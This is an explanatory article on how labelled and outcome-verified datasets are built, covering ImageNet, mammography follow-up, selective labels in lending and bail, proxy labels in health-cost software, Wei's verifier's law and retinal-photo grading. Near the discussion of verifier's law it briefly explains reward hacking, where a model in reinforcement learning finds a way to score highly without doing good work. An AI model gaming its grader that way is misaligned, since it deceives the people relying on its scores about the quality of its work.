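# Labelled, outcome-verified datasets: how they are built, what they cost, and how they pace AI progress

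## Labels, outcomes and how models learn from them

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, each pairing an input with an answer. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these datasets to train models and to measure how well the trained models perform. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In an outcome-verified dataset, the answers record what happened or what a decisive test showed, whereas many other datasets record only what somebody thought. A model learns to reproduce the answers its trainers supply, including the mistakes, so its accuracy depends heavily on where those answers came from.

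A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and writes "suspicious". The image is the input, and the radiologist's word is its label. This is called an expert label because it records the judgement of a qualified person. Some days later a doctor takes a tissue sample, called a biopsy, and a laboratory checks it for cancer. The result gives the same image a second label, called an outcome label. When the two labels disagree, the choice of which to train on determines whether a model learns to reproduce the radiologist's judgement or to predict the biopsy result.

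A hospital without biopsy results might instead use whether it billed the patient for cancer treatment in the following year. This is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. It costs almost nothing, since the billing department already has it, but it misleads when billing doesn't reflect illness, for instance when the patient goes elsewhere for treatment. Outcome labels, however, often come late or never. For example, few people with a clear scan go on to have a biopsy.

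An annotator is anyone who assigns labels, whether a specialist physician or a crowd worker paid by the item. A domain is a kind of work with its own inputs, skills and standards of success, such as reading mammograms or drafting contracts.

### Learning from stored answers

Supervised learning is the standard way to use labelled pairs. Suppose a developer has many thousands of mammograms, each with its biopsy result. The model receives one image as a grid of numbers and returns a probability, say 0.2, that the tissue is cancerous. The training program compares this answer with the stored label using a formula called a loss, which measures how poor the answer was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the biopsy found cancer, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight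 would reduce the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. The model might then return 0.25 for the same image. Many passes through the whole collection reduce the loss further. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1.

For n examples with inputs x and labels y, training looks for the weights w that make this average as small as possible:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p_w(y_i | x_i)

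Here p_w(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the correct label of example i. The formula contains nothing about cancer, so a model that starts from random weights can learn about tumours only from the pairs. If radiologists' opinions replaced the biopsy results as labels, the same code would train the model to imitate radiologists.

A low loss on the training images proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back other labelled examples as a test set and score the finished model on them. When a whole field adopts the same test set and scoring method, they become a benchmark. The same annotators may label a training set and a benchmark at the same time, but the model learns only from the training set, and researchers use the benchmark to measure what it learned.

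Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin differently. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large amount of text and at each point predicts the next word or fragment of a word. No annotator has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the next word, and the loss is the same logarithm as before. What ordinary text mostly lacks is any reliable mark of which statements are true and which pieces of work were any good. A model pretrained on every radiology textbook can produce a fluent account of what tumours look like, and yet none of those books contains the biopsy result for the scan now on the screen. (The division is not perfectly clean. Web pages include exam questions with solutions and photographs with captions, which amount to labelled pairs that nobody set out to collect.)

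### Learning from a grader

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying stored answers. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe how this works for language models. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program, a set of tests or a second model that scores attempts. The model makes an attempt, the grader scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. In a typical coding task, the instruction asks for a bug fix and the grader runs a set of tests on the result, so nobody has to show the model the correct fix. The environment is the software setting in which the model works, here the code and the tools for editing and running it.

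A pass or fail result does not show which step caused it, so common methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts. Barber and Denain point out that the model learns nothing from comparing the attempts if they all pass or all fail. This kind of RL only works if the model already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason it comes after pretraining.

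Unlike supervised learning, RL doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the work, but it does much less to remove the need for someone to establish what counts as right. In the mammogram example, a developer could ask a language model to examine the scan and reason its way to a diagnosis, then have a grader compare the diagnosis with the biopsy result. The model would be free to find its own way of reading the image, but the grader would still need the biopsy result. A grader checking the final answer to a mathematics problem likewise needs the correct answer. Code can be graded without a stored answer, but a person or a program still has to write the tests. Where no program can check the work directly, as with a legal memorandum, the grader may be a model that scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually comes from experts.

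According to Barber and Denain, laboratories don't only use tasks for RL training; they also save successful attempts as examples for supervised training and use some tasks as benchmarks. An employee of one supplier said requests for RL training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

### ImageNet

The best-known labelled dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it in 2006, when most of her colleagues were trying to improve algorithms and the usual image datasets held at most tens of thousands of pictures. She and her team took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each one. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection had reached 14,197,122 images in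 21,841 categories by August 2014.

ImageNet found its labellers through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where businesses paid strangers small sums for small jobs. According to slides from ImageNet's own team, 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Each worker saw a definition and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Because people make mistakes and disagree, several workers voted on each picture. The number of votes depended on the category, so a good consensus on "Burmese cat" might need five voters, far more than on "cat". A separate group checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the accepted images were correct. Later re-examinations of the competition data found higher error rates, and one estimate put the share of wrong labels in one part of it above 6%.

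There is no outcome to check these labels against, in the way a biopsy can check a label on a mammogram. The method worked because nearly everybody can recognise a cat, so agreement among strangers comes close to the truth. There is no reason to expect the same when strangers label mammograms, which take training to read.

From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images with labels. They also received test images without labels, and sent their predictions to a server for scoring. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) separates this benchmark from the much larger database behind it, and notes that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 competition data. The customary score is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is missing from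 the model's five most probable guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues give these winning results for entries that used only the supplied images:

| Year | Training images | Winning top-5 error | Type of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 1,281,167 | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
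| 2014 | 1,281,167 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |

Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. Trained only on the competition's images, it had an error of 16.4%, almost ten points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The team reached the often-quoted figure of 15.3% by adding images from the wider ImageNet collection.

The size of ImageNet mattered to this result, but its 1.2 million images were still rather few for a network with 60 million weights. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit datasets of ImageNet's size with making such a model trainable without severe overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Picking one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so the labels supplied about 12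 million bits in total, far fewer than the number of weights. The team therefore also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and reported that otherwise it would have had to use a much smaller network.

But a labelled set of about this size had been available for two years before that, and the error had barely moved. The method and the hardware were new in 2012, with two graphics processors running for five or six days. After 2012 the competition's training set kept the same size and categories, and the winning error still fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in two years. The labels made the learning possible, but how much a model learned from them also depended on the method.

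### From image tags to expert-written tasks

Anyone with good eyesight and a dictionary definition can confirm that a photograph shows a whippet. Mechanical Turk mostly offered this kind of work, and a job there generally paid a few cents, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), the leading laboratories now rely instead on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, whose vetted experts can handle difficult cases and judgements of quality.

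Barber and Denain found that firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell RL environments and tasks. They trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Demand has since spread to office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. Tagging a picture takes an annotator a few seconds and no training, but someone who writes a task about company accounts must know what a competent accountant would produce, pose a problem that current models sometimes get wrong, and specify how a grader should recognise success. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill in prompting models matter more for this work than expertise in machine learning.

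Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 but gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, so the closure doesn't prove that cheap labelling is over. Mint reports that an organiser of the site's workers described people leaving for rival platforms, so some of the simple work has probably moved there. Quality had also become a problem. In 2023 researchers in Switzerland found that as many as 46% of workers on the site were using AI models to do their tasks, which defeats the purpose of paying for human judgement. The case for a shift towards experts rests on trade reporting and on interviews with people who buy and sell tasks, which are decent evidence of what the leading laboratories now pay for but weak evidence of how much simple labelling continues elsewhere.

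ImageNet took about three years of crowd labour and covered one skill, naming things in photographs. A model trained on its 1,000 categories has no output for "malignant". To train a model that did, researchers had to collect mammograms and find out what happened to the patients. Similarly, a laboratory that wants its model to handle expense claims now commissions tasks about expense claims. If every kind of work requires its own collection, and each collection takes years, then AI will advance one domain at a time, only as fast as people can record outcomes and experts can label examples. There is some reason to doubt this, because ImageNet error fell after 2012 although the training set did not grow, and pretraining draws on writing from every field at once. This section explains why a new domain still needs its own examples and how that affects the speed of progress.

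## What counts as a verified outcome

A verified label depends on the facts rather than on anyone's belief about them. Verification is a matter of degree. The weakest labels rest on one person's opinion, while stronger ones rest on agreement among experts, a decisive test, the observed result or, in a few subjects, a formal proof.

### Degrees of verification

Mammography datasets contain examples of most of these. For *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, researchers collected scans from Valenciennes Hospital in France and had one radiologist with 13 years of experience rate each exam on the standard scale of suspicion. They called his ratings the gold standard. A high score against such labels shows only that a program agrees with this radiologist, who may be wrong.

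Agreement among experts removes individual slips but not shared mistakes. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, confer if they differ, and call in a third if they still can't agree. *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer* covers 63,895 women who went through this process in one region between 2003 and 2014. The radiologists recalled 3,792 of them for further examination, and doctors found cancer in 979, about one in four. Another 413 women had interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The programme accepts many false alarms because a recall only means that a woman needs a closer look. But a developer who used recalls as labels for cancer would wrongly label 2,813 healthy women as having cancer and would miss the 413 interval cancers.

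A decisive test directly examines the thing being labelled, as a biopsy examines tissue. It can still fail, for instance when the needle misses the tumour. An observed result is what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid or a woman stayed free of cancer. This is often exactly what the developer wants to predict, but it also depends on luck and other people's actions, as when a creditworthy borrower loses her job and defaults.

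Formal proof can verify results in mathematics and some properties of software. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so verification doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on waiting for later events. People still have to trust the checker. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides on checking machine-made proofs, says that a weak system is easier to trust because it handles only small steps. A proof also establishes only the statement written in formal language, which may differ from what its writer meant.

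The table applies these degrees to four kinds of work.

| Work | What would verify the label | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The repayment record | After a few missed payments if the borrower defaults; at the end of the term if not |
| Mammogram, cancer present | A biopsy | Days or weeks after the scan |
| Mammogram, no cancer | Later clear screenings, with no diagnosis in between | Two to six years after the scan |
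| Legal brief, accuracy of its citations | Looking up the cases | Within hours |
| Legal brief, quality of its argument | Agreement among experienced lawyers | As soon as they have read it |
| Business forecast | The actual figure | When the forecast period ends |

The table omits the court's ruling because it depends on more than the quality of the legal argument. A strong brief can lose a case with bad facts, and no court rehears the same case with a different brief to see whether the result changes. The ruling also arrives months or years later. Expert agreement is probably the best available label for the quality of legal argument.

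A business forecast looks easier to verify, provided it names a quantity. Economists call information verifiable if a contract or a court could rely on it, and Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* contrasts whether it rains in your city tomorrow with whether you feel discouraged tomorrow. "Sales will exceed $10 million next year" is verifiable, like the rain, but "The brand will grow stronger" isn't until someone chooses a measure. Even with a clear quantity, one result can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 70% chance. Checking that requires many such forecasts, about 70% of which should come true.

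### Outcomes that arrive late

Dataset makers have to decide how long to wait before labelling a scan "no cancer", because a cancer could always be diagnosed later. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British dataset of 26,000 women. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan and found 526, or 2.0%. They chose that period to include almost all the cancers that a reader could have detected on the original images. It runs slightly past the next routine screening, since the UK invites women every three years. A Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, was stricter for one group of scans. It counted a woman as healthy only after two further clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

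If researchers stop following patients too soon after screening, they record missed cancers as healthy tissue. Of 130,031 exams, the Norwegian researchers kept 129,385 after exclusions, including 739 with cancers found at screening and 208 with interval cancers. If they had relied on the screening results alone, they would have labelled those 208 exams healthy and missed more than a fifth of all the cancers. A comparison between an AI tool and radiologists based on those labels would not penalise the tool for overlooking the same tumours as the radiologists.

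Published studies of AI readers show this effect. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports cancer rates of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that followed the women for another 12 or 24 months. The studies drew on different countries and hospitals, so follow-up can't explain the whole difference.

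Waiting longer also has drawbacks. A tumour that doctors find six years after a scan may not have existed on the day of the scan, in which case the scan is labelled "cancer" but shows healthy tissue. The makers of a Swedish dataset used in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* let users decide which cases to count by grouping exams by time to diagnosis: under 60 days, 60 to 729 days, or longer, up to seven years. A developer training a detector might use only the shortest group, while one predicting future risk might want the others. Six years of follow-up also requires scans that are at least six years old, from the machines of that time.

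### Outcomes seen only for some cases

Some outcomes can never be verified because a person's decision prevents anyone from observing them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The available labels therefore come from defendants whom judges considered safe, and a developer who wants to improve on the judges has no labels for the rest.

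Lenders face the same difficulty with the people they turn down. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies small loans made in Spain by the lender Monedo. A borrower counted as "bad" after falling behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo had also approved a batch of applications at random, including ones it would normally refuse, which lenders rarely do.

| Applications | Number | Share that went bad |
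|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the usual way | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The bad rate in the random batch is 1.7 times the rate among accepted applicants, which suggests how misleading the usual records are. The three rows aren't quite consistent, though. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had gone bad, the rate for accepted and refused applicants together would be only about 58%, which is below the random batch's rate. Either the random loans came from a different mix of people or, more likely, the dataset includes only some of the refusals. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that Monedo used to accept between 20% and 40% of applicants. If so, and if the random batch represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those refused would have gone bad. The rest would have repaid, but a lender can't identify them from its ordinary records.

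A model trained on such records can learn false patterns. Suppose a lender refuses everyone without a steady job, except for a few applicants who impress the branch manager, and those few repay. In the records, a steady job will then appear to make no difference to repayment. If the lender had based its decisions only on facts in its database, a statistician could partly correct for the selection, at least for the kinds of applicants it had sometimes accepted. But the database doesn't include the manager's impressions, so the statistician can't make that correction.

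Records that cover only accepted borrowers distort a model's testing as well as its training. In simulated lending data, Kozodoi and colleagues used past accepted borrowers to estimate that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that used real loans, ranked many versions of one model by how well they separated good from bad borrowers, first among accepted applicants and then in an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so a lender that picked the best version on its own records might have done little better than picking at random.

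Lending at random solves the problem, but the lender has to pay for the defaults. Guessing the missing labels is cheaper but achieves less. In simulations, the technique that Kozodoi and colleagues proposed in 2024 for labelling refused applicants recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selection. They concluded that such methods have modest potential.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers in a method they call contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, and the court assigns cases at random. The researcher starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and treats as detained those the model rates riskiest, until only 80% of that judge's caseload remains free. The outcomes for the remaining defendants are known, so the researcher can compare their rate of missed court dates with the rate among defendants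 the strict judge released. The method can't test a model that releases more people than the lenient judge did, because there are no outcomes for the defendants that judge kept in jail.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) similarly used the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City, and report that correcting for the missing outcomes made their predictions more accurate. The problem has persisted as AI has improved, because a better model doesn't supply the missing repayment record. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that the data available for judging a new system usually come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

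### Who gets the decisive test

Medical statisticians identified a version of this problem decades earlier and named it verification bias. Doctors mostly order a biopsy when an earlier, cheaper test looks abnormal, so biopsy records include few people whose first test looked normal. Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for this bias in 1983.

Suppose doctors test 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The test flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity), so it flags 80 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The doctors then biopsy everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative.

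| Test result | All ill | All healthy | Ill and biopsied | Healthy and biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 990 | 80 | 990 |
| Negative | 20 | 8,910 | 2 | 891 |

A researcher who uses only the biopsied patients will calculate:

Apparent sensitivity = 80 / (80 + 2) ≈ 98%

Apparent specificity = 891 / (891 + 990) ≈ 47%

Every biopsy in this example is correct, but both estimates of the test's accuracy are badly wrong. The test seems to detect nearly everyone who is ill and to falsely flag half of all healthy people, but it actually detects four in five ill people and falsely flags one in ten healthy people.

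The correction divides each count by the fraction of its row that doctors biopsied. Two ill patients in a 10% sample stand for 20, and 891 healthy ones stand for 8,910, which restores the true figures of 80% and 90%. This assumes that the test result alone determined who got a biopsy. If doctors also biopsied patients who had a lump or a family history, the ill patients in the sample no longer represent those outside it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that even the test's predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, can then be wrong.

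The correction also depends on very small numbers, which in the example means two patients. The biopsied group would have about a one in eight chance of containing none of the 20 missed patients, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%. It would have about the same chance of containing four or more, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 67% or lower. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, simulated this problem with 5,000 patients, of whom about 10% had a verified result. They measured accuracy as the probability that an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one, and set the true value at 0.75. Five random selections from the same patients gave corrected values from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.85. Cronin and Vickers estimate that such a study is no more precise than one with 100 fully verified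 patients.

Older reviews suggest that researchers often ignored verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary disease.

Developers of AI readers usually count patients without a biopsy as healthy instead of discarding them. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* describes a dataset of 229,426 exams, only 5,832 of which had a biopsy within 120 days. The researchers labelled all the others as having no finding, which is surely right for most women. In the worked example, the same rule would mislabel only 18 of 10,000 patients, but those 18 are nearly a fifth of all who are ill. They are also the patients the existing test missed, so training on these labels would teach a new model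 to miss them too.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A label can arrive on time, cover every patient and be perfectly accurate, yet record something other than the intended outcome. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to some patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used product gave patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

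The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of that patient's care the following year. Its makers left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, matching each score with the person's later health records.

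At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

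Yet the software predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias came from using cost as the label, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, trouble getting to appointments, and mistrust or discrimination in the clinic. If less money is spent on one group for the same level of illness, an accurate forecast of spending will understate how ill its members are.

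The researchers isolated the effect of the label by training new models on the hospital's own data that differed only in the quantity they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

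The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy for health, because patients who avoid doctors have fewer of their conditions diagnosed. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. These measurements also require a visit to a clinic, but they don't depend on spending. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, the true gap in health was probably larger than the count of conditions suggests.

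According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. By one measure, the new label reduced the bias by 86%, though HealthExec reports 84%. Later guidance for makers of health datasets, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, recommends that they state who chose each label and how, and warn users where a proxy stands in for the real outcome. Its example of a proxy is health-care cost.

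### Wei's claim about easy checks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of checking a task largely determines whether AI will learn it. He observes that many tasks take much less work to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to confirm. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves health takes years.

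Wei derives from this what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Under these conditions a model can make many attempts and learn from each one.

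Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few famous ones to compare with the easy ones. He also doesn't measure ease of training, so "proportional" is best read loosely. The mechanism is still plausible, since a training method that learns from scores will learn faster if the scores are accurate and easy to obtain.

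Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems whose solutions can be checked from the problem alone from those that require privileged information, such as a stored answer. Checking a mammogram reading requires a stored answer. Mammography meets hardly any of Wei's conditions until the biopsy results and years of follow-up are on file. After that, a computer can check a million diagnoses in moments, and the task meets all the conditions about as well as a sudoku does. For mammograms and loans, Wei's claim therefore covers how easily a model learns after someone has collected the outcomes, but not how long collecting them takes.

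The health-cost software is a harder test of the claim because its predictions were easy to check from the start. Nobody disputes the total on an insurance record, a computer can look up millions of them at once, and dollar amounts are easy to rank. The software learned to predict costs, as Wei would expect, but the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients.

The fourth condition failed because the check did not follow the quality of the solution. Wei calls this condition "low noise", which understates the danger. Random errors in a label tend to cancel out over enough patients, but the shortfall in spending on Black patients was systematic, so more data would only have taught the model to reproduce it more exactly. Monedo-style lending records have a similar defect. Past repayments are objective and quick to look up, but in the 2019 experiment they were almost useless for choosing between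 models. The danger grows in reinforcement learning, because a model that makes thousands of attempts may find a way to score highly without doing good work and then repeat it, which is known as reward hacking.

So Wei's claim holds up well for whatever quantity the check measures. Whether it also holds for the task people care about depends on the fourth condition, which a developer can test only by comparing the easy check with a better one on at least some cases. A small comparison can be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that picked out the biased cost label with data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But for some work, the only better measure is expert opinion. For example, a program can confirm in seconds that every case cited in a legal brief exists, but a model trained on that check alone would learn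 to cite real cases without learning to choose ones that help the client.

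## Building a labelled dataset from real records

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of vision loss. Early treatment can save sight, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and look for tiny bulges and bleeds. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Google turned 128,175 of these photographs into a training set. The team paid 54 doctors to grade them, and each photograph was graded three to seven times. The labels rest on what doctors saw in a picture, not on a separate test like the biopsy that can settle a dispute over a mammogram, so their quality depended heavily on how the team organised the grading.

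### Defining the label

Clinicians have to define the label, because the definition depends on what a clinic will do with the answer. Gulshan and colleagues used a standard international scale with five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. They called a case "referable" if it was moderate or worse, because guidelines recommend closer follow-up than yearly screening from that grade. Swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina, also made a case referable. A flat photograph doesn't show swelling well, so the doctors looked for hard exudates, the deposits left by leaking vessels, within a set distance of the macula. The team described this label as a proxy.

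Changing the definition of a referable case can greatly change a system's apparent accuracy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Dutch test of another retinal system, IDx-DR. The system caught 91% of referable cases when three specialists graded by a European scale, but only 68% when they used the international one.

The Google team's doctors recorded a full grade for each photograph, not just a yes or no. If guidelines later change the threshold for referral, a programmer can recompute the labels without having the photographs graded again.

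### Getting and sampling the records

Before developers can label records, they need permission to see them, which involves hospital staff, lawyers and ethics boards. The photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. Before Google received them, the suppliers removed identifying details under the "Safe Harbor" rule of the US health-privacy law, and an outside ethics board granted the project an exemption. Google paid EyePACS and two of the hospitals to extract, de-identify and transfer the images. The records were still incomplete, with the patient's age and sex available for only 66% of the images and a code showing which images came from the same person for 89%.

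Public records can also raise privacy problems. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) removed account names and links from a dataset of Reddit comments to satisfy the data-protection law of the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had to leave the wording intact because annotators needed it, and acknowledges that a web search could still trace a comment to its writer.

Someone with statistical training then has to choose which cases to include. Most people who attend screening have healthy eyes, so a random sample would waste much of the doctors' time. The Google team included extra abnormal photographs, and 28.1% of the photographs in its development set were referable, compared with 7.8% in a random sample from EyePACS clinics.

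Adding abnormal cases helps in training but would mislead in testing. At one setting, the finished model caught 97.5% of referable cases in the random sample and cleared 93.4% of the others. At those rates, about 56% of its alarms would be correct with the clinics' ordinary mix of patients, compared with 85% with the development set's mix. The team therefore didn't add abnormal cases to its test sets. No sampling scheme could include people who never came for screening, so these records have the same selection problem as the bail and loan records.

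### Writing the guide

The project's experts write a labelling guide so that annotators know how to apply the definition to awkward cases. They usually find out what the guide is missing only after people start using it.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 new photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. When grading the macula, some of the specialists turned out to have counted exudates within two disc diameters instead of the one set by the protocol (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The specialists had to reassess every photograph that might show swelling, and the researchers dropped the specialists' separate macular grades from the analysis.

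The retinopathy scale also had gaps. For example, it did not specify whether a photograph with many bleeds around the macula was moderate or severe. Once the specialists agreed on sharper definitions, many of their disagreements disappeared. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

Even a detailed guide can fail if annotators misread it. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked people to mark what German restaurant reviews said about food, service, ambience and price. Two students marked every topic that a review did not mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. On a scale where 100 means identical labels, agreement among the students fell to about 50 in two batches, compared with above 80 in most. The researchers added a warning to the screen before crowd workers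 did the same task.

The same project shows a better way to train annotators. Two experts who labelled the test sentences compared their answers after each batch, discussed the differences and revised the guide. On the harder version of the task, their agreement rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last.

Sometimes annotators' answers are marked wrong because of a mistake in the guide. Hartmann asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group (plural), one particular person, or anyone of a certain kind (generic). His guide classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but it also classed statements about all members of a class as generic. Many annotators seem to have followed the second rule. Language models generally followed the guide, so their answers did not reveal the contradiction. Hartmann revised his categories because of the human "errors", although these had lowered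 the better annotators' accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Choosing the annotators

The 54 doctors who graded photographs for Google were licensed ophthalmologists or trainees in their final year. The trainees did no worse, though only three of them graded more than 1,000 images. Workloads ranged from 20 images to 62,508, with a median of 2,021. The average was 9,774, so the doctors made about 528,000 gradings in all, and the busiest one made nearly 12% of them. If that doctor habitually overlooked faint bleeds, a large part of the dataset was affected.

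The team checked for unreliable graders by sending about a tenth of the images back to the same doctor for a second reading. Only 16 of the 54 doctors had graded enough repeats for a useful measure of their consistency, and these 16 agreed with their own earlier decision on whether to refer the patient 94% of the time.

Projects without access to hospital doctors have to find expertise elsewhere, and asking people whether they have it doesn't work well. Hartmann recruited crowd workers who claimed skills in "English language", crowd workers who didn't, and students who had done well in linguistics classes at his university. The crowd workers who claimed the skills were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. The students reached 80.8%, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. There were only seven students, so their lead could be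 due to chance.

Language models are now an alternative to human annotators for this work. Hartmann compared his 73 annotators with more than 40 combinations of models and prompts on 174 comments. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, scored 94.5%, while a majority vote of the linguistically trained annotators scored 86.2%. Only one person did better than the model, scoring 95.7% on a smaller and apparently harder set of comments. The answer key was Hartmann's judgement, which he had checked against a colleague's. He had also removed the truly ambiguous comments, which probably helped the models, because he found that they were poor at recognising when a comment needed more context. Kimi K3 was weakest on "they" for one particular person, which is the newest use and the one that linguists most want to study.

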